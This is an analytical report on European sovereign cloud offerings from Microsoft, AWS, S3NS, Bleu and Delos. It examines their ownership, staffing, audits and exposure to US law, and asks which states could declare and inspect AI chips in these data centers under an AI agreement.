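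ITPro's *What the new Microsoft Sovereign Cloud push means for European customers* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also said the company would go to court against any US order to cut off European customers. By November 2025, all relevant government contracts included Microsoft's promises to keep services running. The danger of such an order is more than theoretical, since Chatelain pointed out that the United States had used legal tools designed against terrorism to sanction judges of the International Criminal Court.

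Microsoft's promise to litigate is believable because it fought the Irish email warrant for more than four years, until the CLOUD Act ended the dispute. Contesting an order can give a customer time to move its data, but the promise does not commit Microsoft to disobeying the order if it loses.

De Bilbao confirmed in May 2026 that Microsoft is contractually required to challenge demands for data, but her opening statement mentioned neither the European board nor Data Guardian. The board and the contract terms have been in place since 2025. Of these commitments, European approval of every remote connection, as first announced, has the least public evidence behind it.

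One of Microsoft's offers, Azure Local, does change the operator, because customers run the software on machines in their own buildings. Microsoft extended the system from 16 servers to hundreds, added support for newer AI chips, and planned a version for early 2026 that needs no connection to its cloud. An inspector would have to deal with the customer about a disconnected installation, because Microsoft might not know what the installation was doing. Microsoft also supplies two clouds that other companies own and run, Bleu in France and Delos Cloud in Germany.

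### Who could declare and open a Microsoft data center

Ireland is a convenient example for the four tests because Microsoft has data centers there and the email dispute began with one of them. The answers below are inferences from the law and Microsoft's published arrangements.

The United States could get information about more of Microsoft's European sites than Ireland could, but Irish officials could visit the sites in Ireland and count the chips. Microsoft's headquarters presumably has, or can get, chip inventories and usage records for all its European sites. The US government could ask for them together, though it would need a legal power suited to checking a treaty. Ireland could ask Microsoft only about the Irish sites, and some of the relevant logs might be in America.

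The United States can compel Microsoft by threatening the parent company with penalties, and Ireland can do so by threatening its local business and staff. Ireland has less power over the engineers abroad who help run the service, but Microsoft would have strong commercial reasons not to defy a country where it has expensive buildings.

Only Ireland can admit inspectors, though a US order could make Microsoft prepare the records and tell its staff to cooperate. If both governments wanted the visit, this would probably be the easiest kind of cloud to inspect, because one company controls the data halls, the records and the software. If the US government objected, Ireland could still let inspectors in to count the racks, but they might not get the design documents or logs that Microsoft keeps in the United States.

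Other states would have reason to doubt a declaration from either government alone. The United States would need Ireland's permission to send officials to check Microsoft's figures, and a rival might suspect it of protecting an American company. Ireland could support its chip count by letting inspectors repeat it, but its account of what the chips had been doing would still depend on Microsoft's software and records. A joint declaration, with access to both the site and the records in America, would be easier to believe.

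## The AWS European Sovereign Cloud: German companies owned by Amazon

Microsoft runs its EU Data Boundary itself. AWS also fully owns its European Sovereign Cloud, but German companies with European directors and staff run it. German authorities can therefore reach more people and records there than Irish authorities can at a Microsoft site. It is also less clear what the American parent could obtain if its German companies resisted.

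### What Amazon opened

The cloud opened on 15 January 2026 with more than 90 services, according to Amazon (2026). AWS as a whole has about 240. heise online's *Amazon's EU Cloud* reports that the first customers had already been on the platform for about six weeks when it opened. Early customers include the energy company EWE and a medical university in Brandenburg. Amazon plans to invest more than €7.8 billion in the German part of the cloud by 2040, according to PPC Land's *AWS launches European Sovereign Cloud to address data sovereignty concerns*.

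AWS calls the Brandenburg installation a "region". A region has several zones with separate power and networks, each with one or more data centers, so inspectors would have several buildings to visit. A treaty declaration would have to include the data centers' addresses. When Amazon presented its plan for the German companies in 2025, it had not yet announced their exact locations, according to heise online's *Technically and legally independent*.

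Amazon plans to put part of the cloud outside Germany, in smaller sites called Local Zones in Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal. Customers can also have AWS install and manage equipment in their own buildings, in the countries they choose.

### The German companies and their directors

The cloud belongs to four companies, each a GmbH (a German private limited company). AWS has published each company's role, and the right-hand column is an inference from those roles.

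| Company | Role | What a German authority might ask it for |
|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud GmbH | Parent of the other three | Accounts, directors' decisions, instructions from Amazon |
| Amazon Data Services European Sovereign Cloud GmbH | Owns and operates the infrastructure | Addresses, building plans, the inventory of AI chips |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud Development Centre GmbH | Employs the staff who run the services | Usage records, logs, and people who can explain them |
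| Amazon European Sovereign Cloud Trust Services GmbH | Holds the trust certificates | Proof that a service is what it appears to be |

An authority would need to address its order to the right company. The Luxembourg company that signs contracts with EU customers might also have to help if an inspector wanted to know what a customer had agreed to buy.

The parent company has two managing directors, who both have other roles at Amazon. Stéphane Israël, a French citizen who used to run the rocket company Arianespace, manages operations and also leads AWS's digital sovereignty work globally. Stefan Hoechbauer, a German citizen, oversees corporate governance and compliance and also heads AWS's sales in Germany and central Europe.

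AWS says both directors must act in the interests of the German company. Those interests will usually match Amazon's, since Amazon owns the company, but they could differ if Amazon asked for something that exposed the company to penalties under European law. Hoechbauer, who oversees compliance, would then have to weigh the company's interests against the wishes of the group that employs him in sales.

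The AWS European Sovereign Cloud has an advisory board of five EU citizens who live in the EU. Three are Amazon employees: a public policy executive, a senior lawyer and the director of a monitoring service. The other two are Philippe Lavigne, a retired French general who held a senior NATO command, and Sinéad McSweeney, a former policy executive at Twitter. Amazon originally planned a board of four with at least one independent member.

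The board mainly advises. According to AWS's *Design approach*, written before the launch, it receives briefings and gives the directors opinions on matters such as access controls, staffing rules and the cloud's ability to run independently. AWS says the board is legally required to act in the cloud's best interest.

Under the cloud's contract addendum (AWS, 2025), AWS must give customers 12 months' notice before materially changing the parent company's articles of association. It can skip the notice if the change is necessary to comply with the law, or if the board unanimously agrees that the change would not harm the cloud's independence or AWS's obligations to customers. Either independent board member could therefore prevent a quick change that isn't legally necessary, but the addendum would still let Amazon make it after 12 months' notice.

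### Running apart from the rest of AWS

AWS built the cloud as a separate "partition", which shares no accounts with the rest of AWS, so a company with an ordinary AWS account has to open a new one. The cloud has its own systems for identifying and billing users, its own security operations center, and its own domain name servers, which translate web addresses into the numbers that computers use. The names of those servers end in European domains, so a foreign registry could not disable the servers by withdrawing their names.

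Under the contract, the people who run the services must be EU residents or citizens, work for an AWS company registered in the EU, and be in the EU while they work. An American living in Berlin can qualify, although AWS is gradually moving to a staff of only EU citizens. Citizenship could matter in a dispute because the United States has jurisdiction over its nationals wherever they live.

AWS's global teams still develop the services. AWS planned for the European staff to consult specialists elsewhere on difficult faults, under rules AWS would monitor.

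In normal operation, the cloud is also connected to AWS's private global network. Becker (2026), in *AWS*, describes a second link, a controlled transfer point through which AWS brings in checked copies of source code and software updates. According to AWS, only a small amount of approved routine information leaves through this transfer point.

At the launch, Claudia Plattner, president of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency (the BSI), said that someone still had to test whether the cloud could work without its connections to the United States. AWS ran an exercise on 24 October 2026. The plan was to disconnect the cloud from the global network for several hours, shut down the transfer point and send traffic through European internet providers instead. EU-resident staff were to do this using only the cloud's own hardware and software. AWS reported that the exercise succeeded and called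 it the first public test of its kind.

An exercise lasting a few hours can expose a hidden dependence on, say, an American server that checks passwords. AWS designed the cloud to run "indefinitely" on its own, but such a short exercise can't show how it would cope after months without security updates from Amazon, when the European staff would have to maintain the services using their copy of the source code. AWS also planned the exercise and reported the result itself, so it is weaker evidence than a test run by the BSI.

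An AI agreement would benefit because the records would stay in Germany during a dispute with the US. If the US government told Amazon to cut the connection, German officials could still get billing and usage data from the German companies.

Some information goes to the United States in normal times. Before the launch, AWS said that operational data such as internal system metrics may leave the EU, and that it would use this data for managing capacity, monitoring performance and security. To manage capacity, AWS has to know roughly how much equipment a site has and how busy it is. Amazon's headquarters may therefore know approximately how many AI chips are in Brandenburg without asking the German companies for an inventory. US authorities could obtain such figures by ordering the parent to produce them, even if no one in Germany cooperated.

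### The Nitro system

Cloud providers divide each server among several customers. On an ordinary shared server, an administrator who controls the software that divides it might also be able to see customers' work. AWS designed its Nitro system, a combination of specialized hardware and software, to prevent administrators from doing this.

The Brandenburg region is the first in which all of AWS's rented machines use Nitro. AWS claims that its staff cannot reach customers' content on these machines, and it has put this claim in its service terms. Nitro also logs every use of its administrative commands and requires authorization for each one.

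AWS commissioned NCC Group to review Nitro's design. The review does not establish that every machine in Brandenburg matches that design, or that a later software update could not change it. Someone would have to examine the installed machines and software to check.

### What auditors have checked

AWS has obtained two attestation reports and seven international certificates for the cloud. One report uses SOC 2, an American accounting standard for checking a service provider's controls. The other uses C5, the BSI's cloud security standard. Together they cover 69 services.

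The SOC 2 auditors examined several features that distinguish this cloud from the rest of AWS, including its European corporate structure, EU-resident staff, restrictions on where data goes, and separation from other regions. They worked partly from the Sovereign Reference Framework, a list of requirements and controls that AWS wrote. These outside auditors confirmed that AWS had designed and introduced suitable measures to keep its own promises, but they did not decide whether AWS could keep them despite a US court order.

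Both reports are "Type 1", meaning the auditors assessed the design of the controls and whether AWS had put them in place. For a Type 2 report, auditors would also test whether the controls worked over a period of months. The certificates bring the region into AWS's global management systems, which suggests the German companies still follow many procedures written for AWS worldwide.

An AI inspector could get some use from the C5 report because the standard covers asset management, which is how a company keeps track of its equipment. Good methods would make the chip inventory more credible, though an inspector would still have to count the chips. AWS lets the cloud's customers read the reports, and anyone can become a customer, so even a foreign government could probably get them.

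### AI services and an unknown number of chips

Customers can use AI models in the cloud through Bedrock, a service that runs the models for them. AWS has made its first open-weight models available there. Developers of such models publish the trained parameters so that others can run them. Fröhlich and Söldner report in *AWS Sovereign Cloud* that AWS had announced models from OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI, as well as Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite. AWS promises that its staff will have no access to customers' data in Mantle, the system behind the expanded service.

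It is much harder to tell how many AI chips the cloud has. Amazon's launch announcement lists AI among the services and the chip designer Nvidia among the partners, but gives no types or numbers of chips. The investment figure of €7.8 billion, or about €520 million a year if spread evenly over 15 years, does not help much either, because it covers everything Amazon counts as investment in the cloud, not only AI hardware.

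The models on offer do not show how many AI chips the Brandenburg site has, because AWS could serve them to a small number of customers from relatively few chips. Training a leading new model, by contrast, would take an enormous cluster. It is therefore unclear whether the site would be large enough to fall under an AI agreement that covered only the biggest clusters. The German company that owns the infrastructure could determine this from its inventory.

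### Whether ownership undoes the separation

The main objection to AWS's structure is that Amazon owns the whole chain of companies. US courts usually treat such an owner as controlling its subsidiaries' data, so the separate German company could be legally insufficient, InfoQ (2026) reports.

Some customers want more distance from US law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Airbus moves critical apps off AWS to a French cloud* that Airbus is moving 70 critical applications from AWS to Scaleway, a French cloud company, to shield sensitive data from US law. Mogull (2026), in *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud*, calls the AWS sovereign cloud a "tremendous advancement" because Europeans host, run and manage it, but warns businesses to understand its limits.

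AWS's strongest reply is that it can respond to a legal demand only with data it is technically able to obtain. Nitro and encryption keys held by customers prevent AWS from accessing much of the customers' content, whoever owns the company. They work less well for billing and usage records, which AWS needs in readable form to run the business. Those records rely on the German companies' separate management and European law for protection.

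AWS also says that since 2020 it has not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the US. Most of that period came before the Brandenburg cloud opened, so the record mostly covers AWS's ordinary clouds. Because those have less separation, the record is somewhat more reassuring about the new one, but we can't predict from it what would happen if a court insisted on disclosure.

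AWS also argues that the CLOUD Act reaches European providers with US operations too, but that does not reduce Amazon's own exposure. AWS adds that providers can challenge orders that conflict with foreign law, though in a conflict with German law Amazon would have to rely on a US judge's general discretion.

AWS tells customers worried about presidential orders that executive actions cannot create new laws or contradict those passed by Congress. This is true, but Congress has already given presidents broad powers to impose sanctions, which could be used to forbid an American company from serving a particular customer.

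In its contract, AWS promises that if a government requests customer content, it will refer the government to the customer first, notify the customer if it legally can, and challenge any order that conflicts with EU or member state law. If it still has to comply, it will disclose only the minimum necessary. The promise to keep content in the EU has an exception for "a valid and binding order of a governmental body", which is not limited to European governments.

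InfoQ also describes an argument on the technology forum Hacker News about what would happen next. One user suggested that Amazon could tell the US government that its European employees had refused to comply because EU law forbade it. Skeptics replied that AWS could disguise its command to those employees or temporarily send American employees to Europe.

The contract makes the second trick difficult, because a visiting American could not operate the services without being an EU resident or citizen. A disguised command would be harder to rule out, since American teams help write the software that the European staff install. Much would depend on whether the US court believed Amazon had really tried to obtain the data. If the court thought Amazon was using its subsidiary as an excuse, it could fine the parent company.

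### What the German directors could refuse

Under Germany's Limited Liability Companies Act, the shareholders of a GmbH can normally give its managing directors binding instructions and dismiss them at any time, though the company's articles of association can restrict dismissal. The directors do not have to follow an instruction to break the law. The customer contract refers to "additional rights" for the directors and the advisory board in this company's articles. It does not list these rights, but they might limit Amazon's powers further.

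The directors would have their strongest grounds for refusal if they were asked for customers' personal data to satisfy a US order. Handing over the data would be illegal unless the GDPR allowed the transfer. Amazon could dismiss the directors, but their successors would face the same law, and under the contract they would also have to be EU citizens living in the EU.

Usage records about corporate customers may contain little personal data, but the directors could still invoke the Data Act's protection of non-personal data. Their argument would be strongest if Amazon admitted that it wanted the records for the US government. A request that looked like ordinary business reporting would be harder to refuse.

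An inventory of AI chips would be harder still to withhold. German law gives every shareholder in a GmbH the right to be informed about the company's affairs and to inspect its books, and the company's articles cannot remove this right. Directors may refuse if they fear that the shareholder will use the information for outside purposes and harm the company, but the refusal needs a shareholders' resolution, and Amazon controls that vote. The directors could cite the Data Act if they knew a US order had prompted the request, but by then Amazon might already have obtained the figures for its accounts or capacity planning.

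Directors would also have less protection if Amazon told them to close the service, because ending a service is not illegal in itself. AWS promises customers 12 months' notice before it discontinues the region, except where closing sooner is "necessary to comply with law", and again the contract does not specify whose law. The directors might argue that a sudden closure would break particular contracts or endanger essential services such as hospitals. That argument would depend on which customers were affected, whereas the GDPR's restrictions would apply to personal data whoever the customer was.

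### Who could declare and open the Brandenburg cloud

Germany could learn more about this cloud than Ireland could about a Microsoft data center, because the company that owns the chips, the company that employs the operators and the billing system are all within its reach. The United States might also know roughly how many chips there are from Amazon's capacity figures, but would find it harder to learn which customers had used the chips.

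Germany also has more ways to compel cooperation than the United States. It could penalize the local companies and their directors, and Amazon could not move several data centers abroad to avoid the penalties. An order would still need a legal basis in German or EU law. The United States can only influence the German companies indirectly, by pressing Amazon to persuade or replace people who may have good legal reasons to refuse.

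Only Germany can consent to inspectors entering the Brandenburg sites. The EU-resident staff who control the doors and systems could escort them without an instruction from Amazon in Seattle. If the US government objected, the visit could go ahead with local records and experts. Inspectors might still need Amazon's help to examine Nitro's design, although Amazon says its engineers in Ireland and Germany contribute to developing it.

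Germany has authority only over the sites within its borders. When the planned sites in Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal open, those states will have to admit inspectors to them, even if the German companies hold the records. Equipment in customers' buildings could be easier to miss. A declaration that listed only the Brandenburg region would omit both the foreign sites and this equipment, so an AI agreement would need to say whether each state should declare the chips on its territory or the operator should report them all together.

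Other states would probably trust a German declaration more than an American one. Germany could let inspectors count the chips and compare the result with the owner's inventory. It would start with some technical knowledge, because the BSI already has a cooperation agreement with AWS and the BSI's president has promised to monitor how the cloud's security and sovereignty features work in practice. A skeptical state could still object that Amazon's software produces the usage records. Germany could partly answer this by comparing the records with independent evidence, such as the site's electricity consumption.

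## S3NS and Bleu: French companies running Google and Microsoft software

AWS gave its Brandenburg cloud European directors and staff but kept ownership. S3NS and Bleu go further, since French companies control both. Google has only a minority stake in S3NS, and Microsoft only licenses its software to Bleu. The owners set up both companies to pass SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's cloud standard, and based much of their structure directly on its text.

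### What SecNumCloud requires

The agency, ANSSI, is part of the French prime minister's services. It revised the standard in March 2022, mainly to add protection against non-European law. Version 3.2, *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), requires a cloud provider to have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU. Companies based outside the EU may not hold, directly or indirectly, more than 24% of the provider's capital or votes individually or 39% together. They also may not have a veto, or the right to appoint most members of the provider's governing bodies, under a contract or the articles of association.

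Suppliers face separate limits, which matter most for Bleu because Microsoft has no shares in it. A non-European supplier must be technically unable to obtain the data in the service. This covers customers' files and technical data that contains information about customers, such as logs, directories and access settings. The supplier must also guarantee the provider "operating autonomy", which ANSSI defines as the ability to keep the service running with the provider's own skills, or with help available from at least two other companies.

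Providers must store and process customers' data in the EU and administer the service from there, but not necessarily in France. A qualified French provider could put its servers in Belgium, which would then be the host state for any inspection. Administrators can be of any nationality, though the provider must vet those with the most powerful access. AWS's plan to staff its German companies entirely with EU citizens is stricter on that point.

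Several of the records that ANSSI makes providers keep could help an AI inspector. The uses in the right-hand column are inferences.

| What the provider must keep | What an AI inspector could do with it |
|---|---|
| An inventory of equipment, with each item's model, location and owner | Count the AI chips and find them in the building |
| An inventory of software, with versions and the machines they run on | See which software controls the chips |
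| Security logs, for at least six months | Look for unusual access or missing periods |
| Past software versions, so that engineers can rebuild the system as it was on a given date | Find out whether someone changed the software before the visit |
| A list of outside companies involved, including building hosts and subcontractors | Learn who else might have records or access |
| A log of entries to the server rooms | Compare it with deliveries and removals of equipment |

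These duties apply only to the equipment and software behind the qualified service. ANSSI lets a qualified provider sell other services, as long as it does not present them as qualified. If a provider used a cluster of AI chips for an unqualified service, the cluster might not appear in the inventory auditors see.

### Audits and the order of August 2026

An approved assessment center audits the provider. LSTI's *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards* explains that an ANSSI officer first approves the evaluation plan. The center then sends ANSSI its findings, including any failures, with references to the evidence. ANSSI makes the decision, which is valid for up to three years, according to its *SecNumCloud pour les fournisseurs de services cloud*.

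Customers' contracts must allow ANSSI and the assessment center to audit the service, but only to check that it meets the standard. The contracts must also bar the provider from disclosing anything about the service to outsiders without the customer's written permission. The French government therefore could not simply bring AI inspectors to an ANSSI audit. It would need a law that gave them access and overrode the confidentiality clause. But it would have an unusual advantage, because one of its own agencies would already know which records existed and how well the provider kept them.

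The French state's cloud policy already directed ministries to use qualified services for sensitive data. *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire* (Boero, 2026) reports that an order from Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu made SecNumCloud qualification a legal requirement wherever private cloud companies host the state's most sensitive data. The order implements the SREN law, a 2024 act on digital security and regulation, and took effect around 22 August 2026.

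Ministries can comply without choosing American technology. Ten days after the order took effect, the French company OVHcloud announced that its public cloud had received the SecNumCloud qualification (Boero, 2026, *Le géant français OVHcloud décroche la prestigieuse qualification SecNumCloud*). But the order makes clouds such as S3NS more likely to hold sensitive government data, which may make France more reluctant to let foreign inspectors in.

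### S3NS and its two shareholders

Thales and Google launched S3NS in 2022. That July the member of parliament Philippe Latombe, in *Offre Google Cloud-Thales*, pointed out that Thales was still the only shareholder and that S3NS had capital of only €10,000. He asked the government whether a joint company would escape the CLOUD Act, since S3NS would be subject to it if Google controlled the company in practice. The government replied in June 2023 by setting out the ownership caps and the ban on vetoes. This answered the question about formal control, but not how much influence Google would have as the supplier of the technology behind almost everything S3NS sells.

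Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering* describes S3NS as "fully controlled by Thales" and gives no figure for Google's stake, which the caps limit to 24%. Forrester's *S3NS Summit Highlights Sovereignty And Trusted Cloud Progress*, published before the qualification, reported that Thales and Google were both non-voting observers in the company's governance. Full control seems incompatible with having no vote, unless Forrester was describing one particular committee.

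ANSSI qualified S3NS for three years on 17 December 2025. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025), which uses the company's legal name, Thales Cloud Sécurisé, covers rented machines, platforms on which customers build applications, and containers (packages that let software run the same way on different machines). Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* adds that the qualification involves annual audits and covers more than twenty services.

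Thales calls S3NS the first company to operate a Google Cloud region independently of Google. S3NS has nearly 200 employees in France, and Thales says only they run the service. The data centers are in the Paris region. According to Forrester, the design involves complete disconnection from the internet or public cloud. Customers still have to reach the service, so this presumably refers to the systems S3NS uses to run it and to their separation from Google's own cloud.

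About thirty customers tried the service before it qualified, including several insurers, the holiday company Club Med and the financial company Qonto. The electricity company EDF has chosen S3NS for strategic data, and Thales uses it for internal systems and sensitive engineering. Because Thales is a defense contractor, an inspector who looked closely at S3NS's workloads might come across military work.

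### How S3NS checks Google's updates

S3NS depends on Google for constant software updates. It puts each update in a quarantine environment that contains no customer data. Automated tools there take each program file apart to work out what it does and run security checks. S3NS then compares the new version's behavior with the old one's and decides whether to install it for customers.

Thales says S3NS updates about five million components a year, or nearly 14,000 a day. People could read only a small fraction of these updates, so checking them depends heavily on automated tools.

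Latombe had raised this problem in 2022. He had heard that S3NS would have three days to examine new software, and thought this much too short if a single delivery from Google contained months of work by hundreds of engineers. He also asked how S3NS would find backdoors, hidden ways for American intelligence agencies to get into the system.

Thales says S3NS has access to Google's source code, but reading the code is only useful if S3NS can confirm that Google built the installed programs from it. S3NS would probably detect an update that openly copied customers' files out of the system through the behavior tests. SecNumCloud also requires providers to be able to inspect and remove data leaving the infrastructure, such as billing information and fault logs, which gives S3NS a second chance to catch such an update. A flaw that looked like an ordinary programming mistake would be much harder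 to find.

An AI inspector would face the same difficulty with the software that measures how much computing each customer uses. Google wrote it, and S3NS can examine it but probably can't prove that it measures usage accurately in every case. S3NS still has better access than AWS's European staff at Brandenburg, who can see the source code only in exceptional cases.

### Bleu and its license from Microsoft

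Orange and Capgemini each own half of Bleu, and each can veto its budget, business plan and senior appointments. Microsoft has no seat on the board. These details come from the European Commission's *Case M.10855* (2023), the merger decision that allowed the two companies to create Bleu.

The European Commission had to decide whether Microsoft would have decisive influence over Bleu. It accepted that the Microsoft license was "indispensable for Bleu to operate", but reasoned that Microsoft could not steer the business by threatening not to renew it because the license would last so long. The published decision withholds the license's length and renewal terms as business secrets, so outsiders can't judge how strong this argument is. The argument will also weaken as the license nears its end. The Commission relied on a term sheet, a summary of what the final contract would contain.

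The license gives Microsoft some influence over who uses Bleu, because it covers only "eligible customers", meaning French public and private bodies that the state has designated as operators of vital or essential services. Microsoft describes the market slightly more broadly, as the French public sector together with critical infrastructure and essential services. Under either description, Bleu could not rent thousands of AI chips to an unknown foreign start-up without breaching its license. An inspector would have fairly few customers to consider, though some would be sensitive.

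Orange and Capgemini founded Bleu in January 2024. According to *Cloud de confiance*, a white paper by Orange Business, Bleu started with two data centers in France and planned to have four. The data centers are separate from Microsoft's cloud regions. Teams in the Paris area and near Rennes run the service around the clock, maintain the hardware and watch for attacks.

Clapaud (2026) reports in *Le cloud Bleu est là* that Bleu became generally available in October 2026 with several dozen services and should have about a hundred by the end of the year.

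It is less clear whether Bleu has the SecNumCloud qualification. ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* said that approval was expected in the first half of 2026, but there is no public confirmation that it came. General availability does not prove that Bleu is qualified, because a company can sell cloud services without the qualification. Orange has the qualification for Cloud Avenue SecNum, but that is a different service from Bleu.

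Without the qualification, Bleu could not host the data covered by the August order or meet the definition of a "cloud de confiance" (trusted cloud) that Orange used when it announced Bleu's commercial launch. Outsiders would also have less reason to believe that Microsoft cannot access the data. The European Commission examined Microsoft's influence over business decisions, whereas ANSSI's evaluation covers what a supplier can technically access.

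### Delos Cloud in Germany

Germany has a similar arrangement in Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP. Microsoft says that Delos, like Bleu, is independently owned and operated, and that it offers Azure (Microsoft's cloud platform) and Microsoft 365 (its office software) to the German public sector. Delos is designed to meet the German government's requirements for cloud platforms.

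In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government said that Germany's C5 cloud security standard had not been recognized as equivalent to SecNumCloud. A good result under C5 therefore would not show that Delos met the French tests on ownership and foreign law.

Delos has a single corporate parent, so its ownership is closer to that of S3NS than to that of Bleu. The parent, SAP, has a large business in the United States, and a US court might ask whether SAP controls Delos's data. In an AI agreement covering Delos, the host state would be Germany instead of France.

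### AI services and chips

None of these companies seems to have published a count of its AI chips. S3NS's qualified services include BigQuery, Google's system for analyzing large amounts of data, but when S3NS qualified in December 2025, Thales was still preparing to add generative AI. Bleu aims to offer all the Azure and Microsoft 365 services, which would eventually include Microsoft's AI tools. It is not clear which of these tools were among the several dozen services available in October 2026. Microsoft's description of Delos does not mention particular AI services.

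Judging by their likely customers, the two clouds will probably need only a modest number of AI chips at first. Orange Business describes a French banking group that is moving 80,000 users to Microsoft Teams on Bleu. An AI assistant for those users would need some AI chips, but far fewer than training a leading model would. S3NS's needs are harder to judge because, unlike Bleu, it has no published restriction on who can be a customer, and a company that wanted to train a model on confidential data might find it attractive.

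SecNumCloud requires an independent review of any major change that could affect the service. If S3NS added a large AI cluster to its qualified service, specialist auditors would probably examine it, and its chips would have to go into the inventory. A French official could then find out how many chips the cluster had without waiting for S3NS to publish anything.

### How far the immunity goes

Thales says that S3NS's qualified cloud offers "immunity from non-European extraterritorial laws". Orange Business made the same claim for Bleu while ANSSI was still evaluating the service, and named the CLOUD Act and FISA. ANSSI was more modest in its decision on S3NS, attesting that the service offers "protection" against non-European law.

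ANSSI attributes this protection to three measures combined: the provider seals off its systems, only the provider can intervene in the machines, and only European law applies. However, a French standard cannot stop a US court from deciding that American law applies too. The standard itself requires providers to list the residual risks from non-European laws designed to collect customers' data without their consent.

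How large those risks are depends on whom the US government tries to order.

A US order to Bleu or S3NS itself would probably fail. Bleu sells only to French organizations, so it lacks the American customers that gave a US court jurisdiction over the German company Scrutinizer. S3NS would weaken its position if it started selling to Americans. Both companies have contracts with American suppliers, but a demand for a customer's files would not arise from them.

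Thales, Orange and Capgemini are easier targets because of their American business, though that alone would not always give a US court jurisdiction. If a court accepted jurisdiction over Thales, it would then ask whether Thales controlled S3NS's data. The statement that Thales fully controls S3NS is reassuring in France, but it could be used against Thales in that court. Thales may also already have some of S3NS's logs, because its security center helps monitor S3NS.

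Orange and Capgemini could have a better defense, because neither can direct Bleu alone and the European Commission found that Bleu would have its own staff and management and run its daily business independently of them. A court might need jurisdiction over both companies before it could expect an order to work. But Orange also sells migration services to Bleu's customers, and an order to Orange might cover the documents from that work without involving Bleu.

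Google and Microsoft are subject to US orders. The separate French companies make the biggest difference here, because Google and Microsoft can truthfully say that they neither hold the data nor have the right to demand it. Amazon can replace the directors of its German companies, but Google should not be able to do that at S3NS because its stake is capped, and Microsoft has no shareholder's rights in Bleu.

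A judge might ask whether the supplier could obtain the data through its software, and SecNumCloud requires that it cannot. The supplier's engineers may sometimes need to help with a difficult fault, but any engineer who has not passed the provider's vetting must connect through a secure gateway while vetted staff watch and can block each action. The US government could try to make Google or Microsoft put a backdoor in an update. The CLOUD Act does not obviously authorize that, and S3NS would have a chance to catch the backdoor while the update is in quarantine.

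The government could also seek the data from the customer. Thales must produce its own files if a US court with jurisdiction over it orders it to, whether those files are in S3NS or in a cabinet in Paris. The same is true of a French bank that has a New York branch and keeps its email in Bleu. SecNumCloud can protect against a foreign order to the cloud company, but it does not change the customer's legal position.

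It also does not rule out spying. ANSSI says the standard ensures robustness against the most common cyberattacks, which is less demanding than resisting a determined American intelligence agency. ANSSI also warns that using software to separate customers on a shared machine is not equivalent to physical separation.

"Immunity" is therefore too strong a word, but a US prosecutor would find it much harder to get a customer's files from S3NS or Bleu than from the AWS cloud in Brandenburg. On ownership alone, Bleu is better placed than S3NS, because its American supplier has no stake and neither French parent can command it. But the evidence for S3NS is stronger, because ANSSI has checked and qualified it.

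### What France and the United States could declare

France could find out more about either cloud than the United States could, although this is again an inference. S3NS and Bleu have their records, managers and staff in France. S3NS must also keep the inventories that ANSSI requires, and so must Bleu if it has qualified.

France might learn more about what customers were computing than Germany could at Brandenburg, where AWS designed the Nitro system to keep its own operators from accessing customers' workloads. ANSSI warns that SecNumCloud offers only contractual promises, not a strong technical guarantee, against access by the provider, and it advises customers who want more protection to encrypt their data themselves. A French court might therefore be able to order S3NS to look at a workload, if the customer had not encrypted it and the technology allowed S3NS to see it.

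The United States would have to rely on what Google and Microsoft happened to know. As a shareholder, Google should see S3NS's accounts, which might show how much the company had spent on equipment. Microsoft has no such right at Bleu. If Bleu's license fees depend on usage, Microsoft may receive figures from which it could estimate Bleu's size, but the published terms do not say how Bleu pays. Neither the accounts nor the usage figures would be a sound basis for declaring how many AI chips a site had, let alone what they were used for.

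France can compel both operators directly if it has a suitable law. It also has influence as a large shareholder in Thales and Orange, though it would hardly need this to enforce its own law. The United States could only press the suppliers or the French parent companies' American businesses. It could threaten to stop software updates, for example, but stopping them might damage the service without producing any records.

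Neither Google, as a minority shareholder, nor Microsoft, as a licensor, can invite inspectors in, and neither should be able to keep them out. SecNumCloud already requires the operator to record visitors' identities and escort them in the server rooms. If an inspector wanted to connect a measuring device to a machine, vetted staff would have to supervise. Latombe noted in 2022 that Google was renting space from American data center companies in France. If S3NS or Bleu also rented space, inspectors might need the landlord's help to check neighboring rooms for undeclared equipment.

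Other states would find a French declaration more convincing than an American one, but they would have particular reasons to doubt it. The French state would be reporting on clouds that its own ministries use, that companies it partly owns helped to set up, and that its own agency audits. If France wanted to hide a military AI project, S3NS or Bleu might be a natural place to do it. Google or Microsoft could help a little by explaining to inspectors how their software's usage records worked, even without any control over the site. France would still have to let the inspectors count the chips themselves and compare the total with the operator's inventory.

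## What the United States still controls: chips, software updates and AI models

French ownership keeps Google and Microsoft from running S3NS and Bleu, but both clouds still depend on American software, and their AI services will almost certainly depend on American-designed chips. The US government can restrict the supply of chips, software and many leading AI models, whoever operates the data center.

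### Rules that follow the chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls on civilian technology with military uses. Its rules cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers between users within a foreign country. A German company that sold its used AI chips to a buyer across town might therefore need an American license.

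Taiwanese factories make most advanced AI chips, so a chip on its way to France may never enter the United States. BIS can still regulate it under the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to certain foreign goods made with US technology or software. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that BIS recently kept this rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips.

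The US bases its claim on where the technology came from, so it does not need an American shareholder, parent company or customer. The claim covers a chip at Bleu as fully as one at the AWS site in Brandenburg.

An ordinary chip sale to France or Germany does not require a license based on destination. BIS does require one for several groups of countries, including China, and since November 2026 for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Greenberg Traurig, BIS confirmed in May 2026 that companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China also need a license, even if they receive the chips elsewhere. A Chinese company building a data center in Frankfurt would therefore need a license, but the French company Thales would not.

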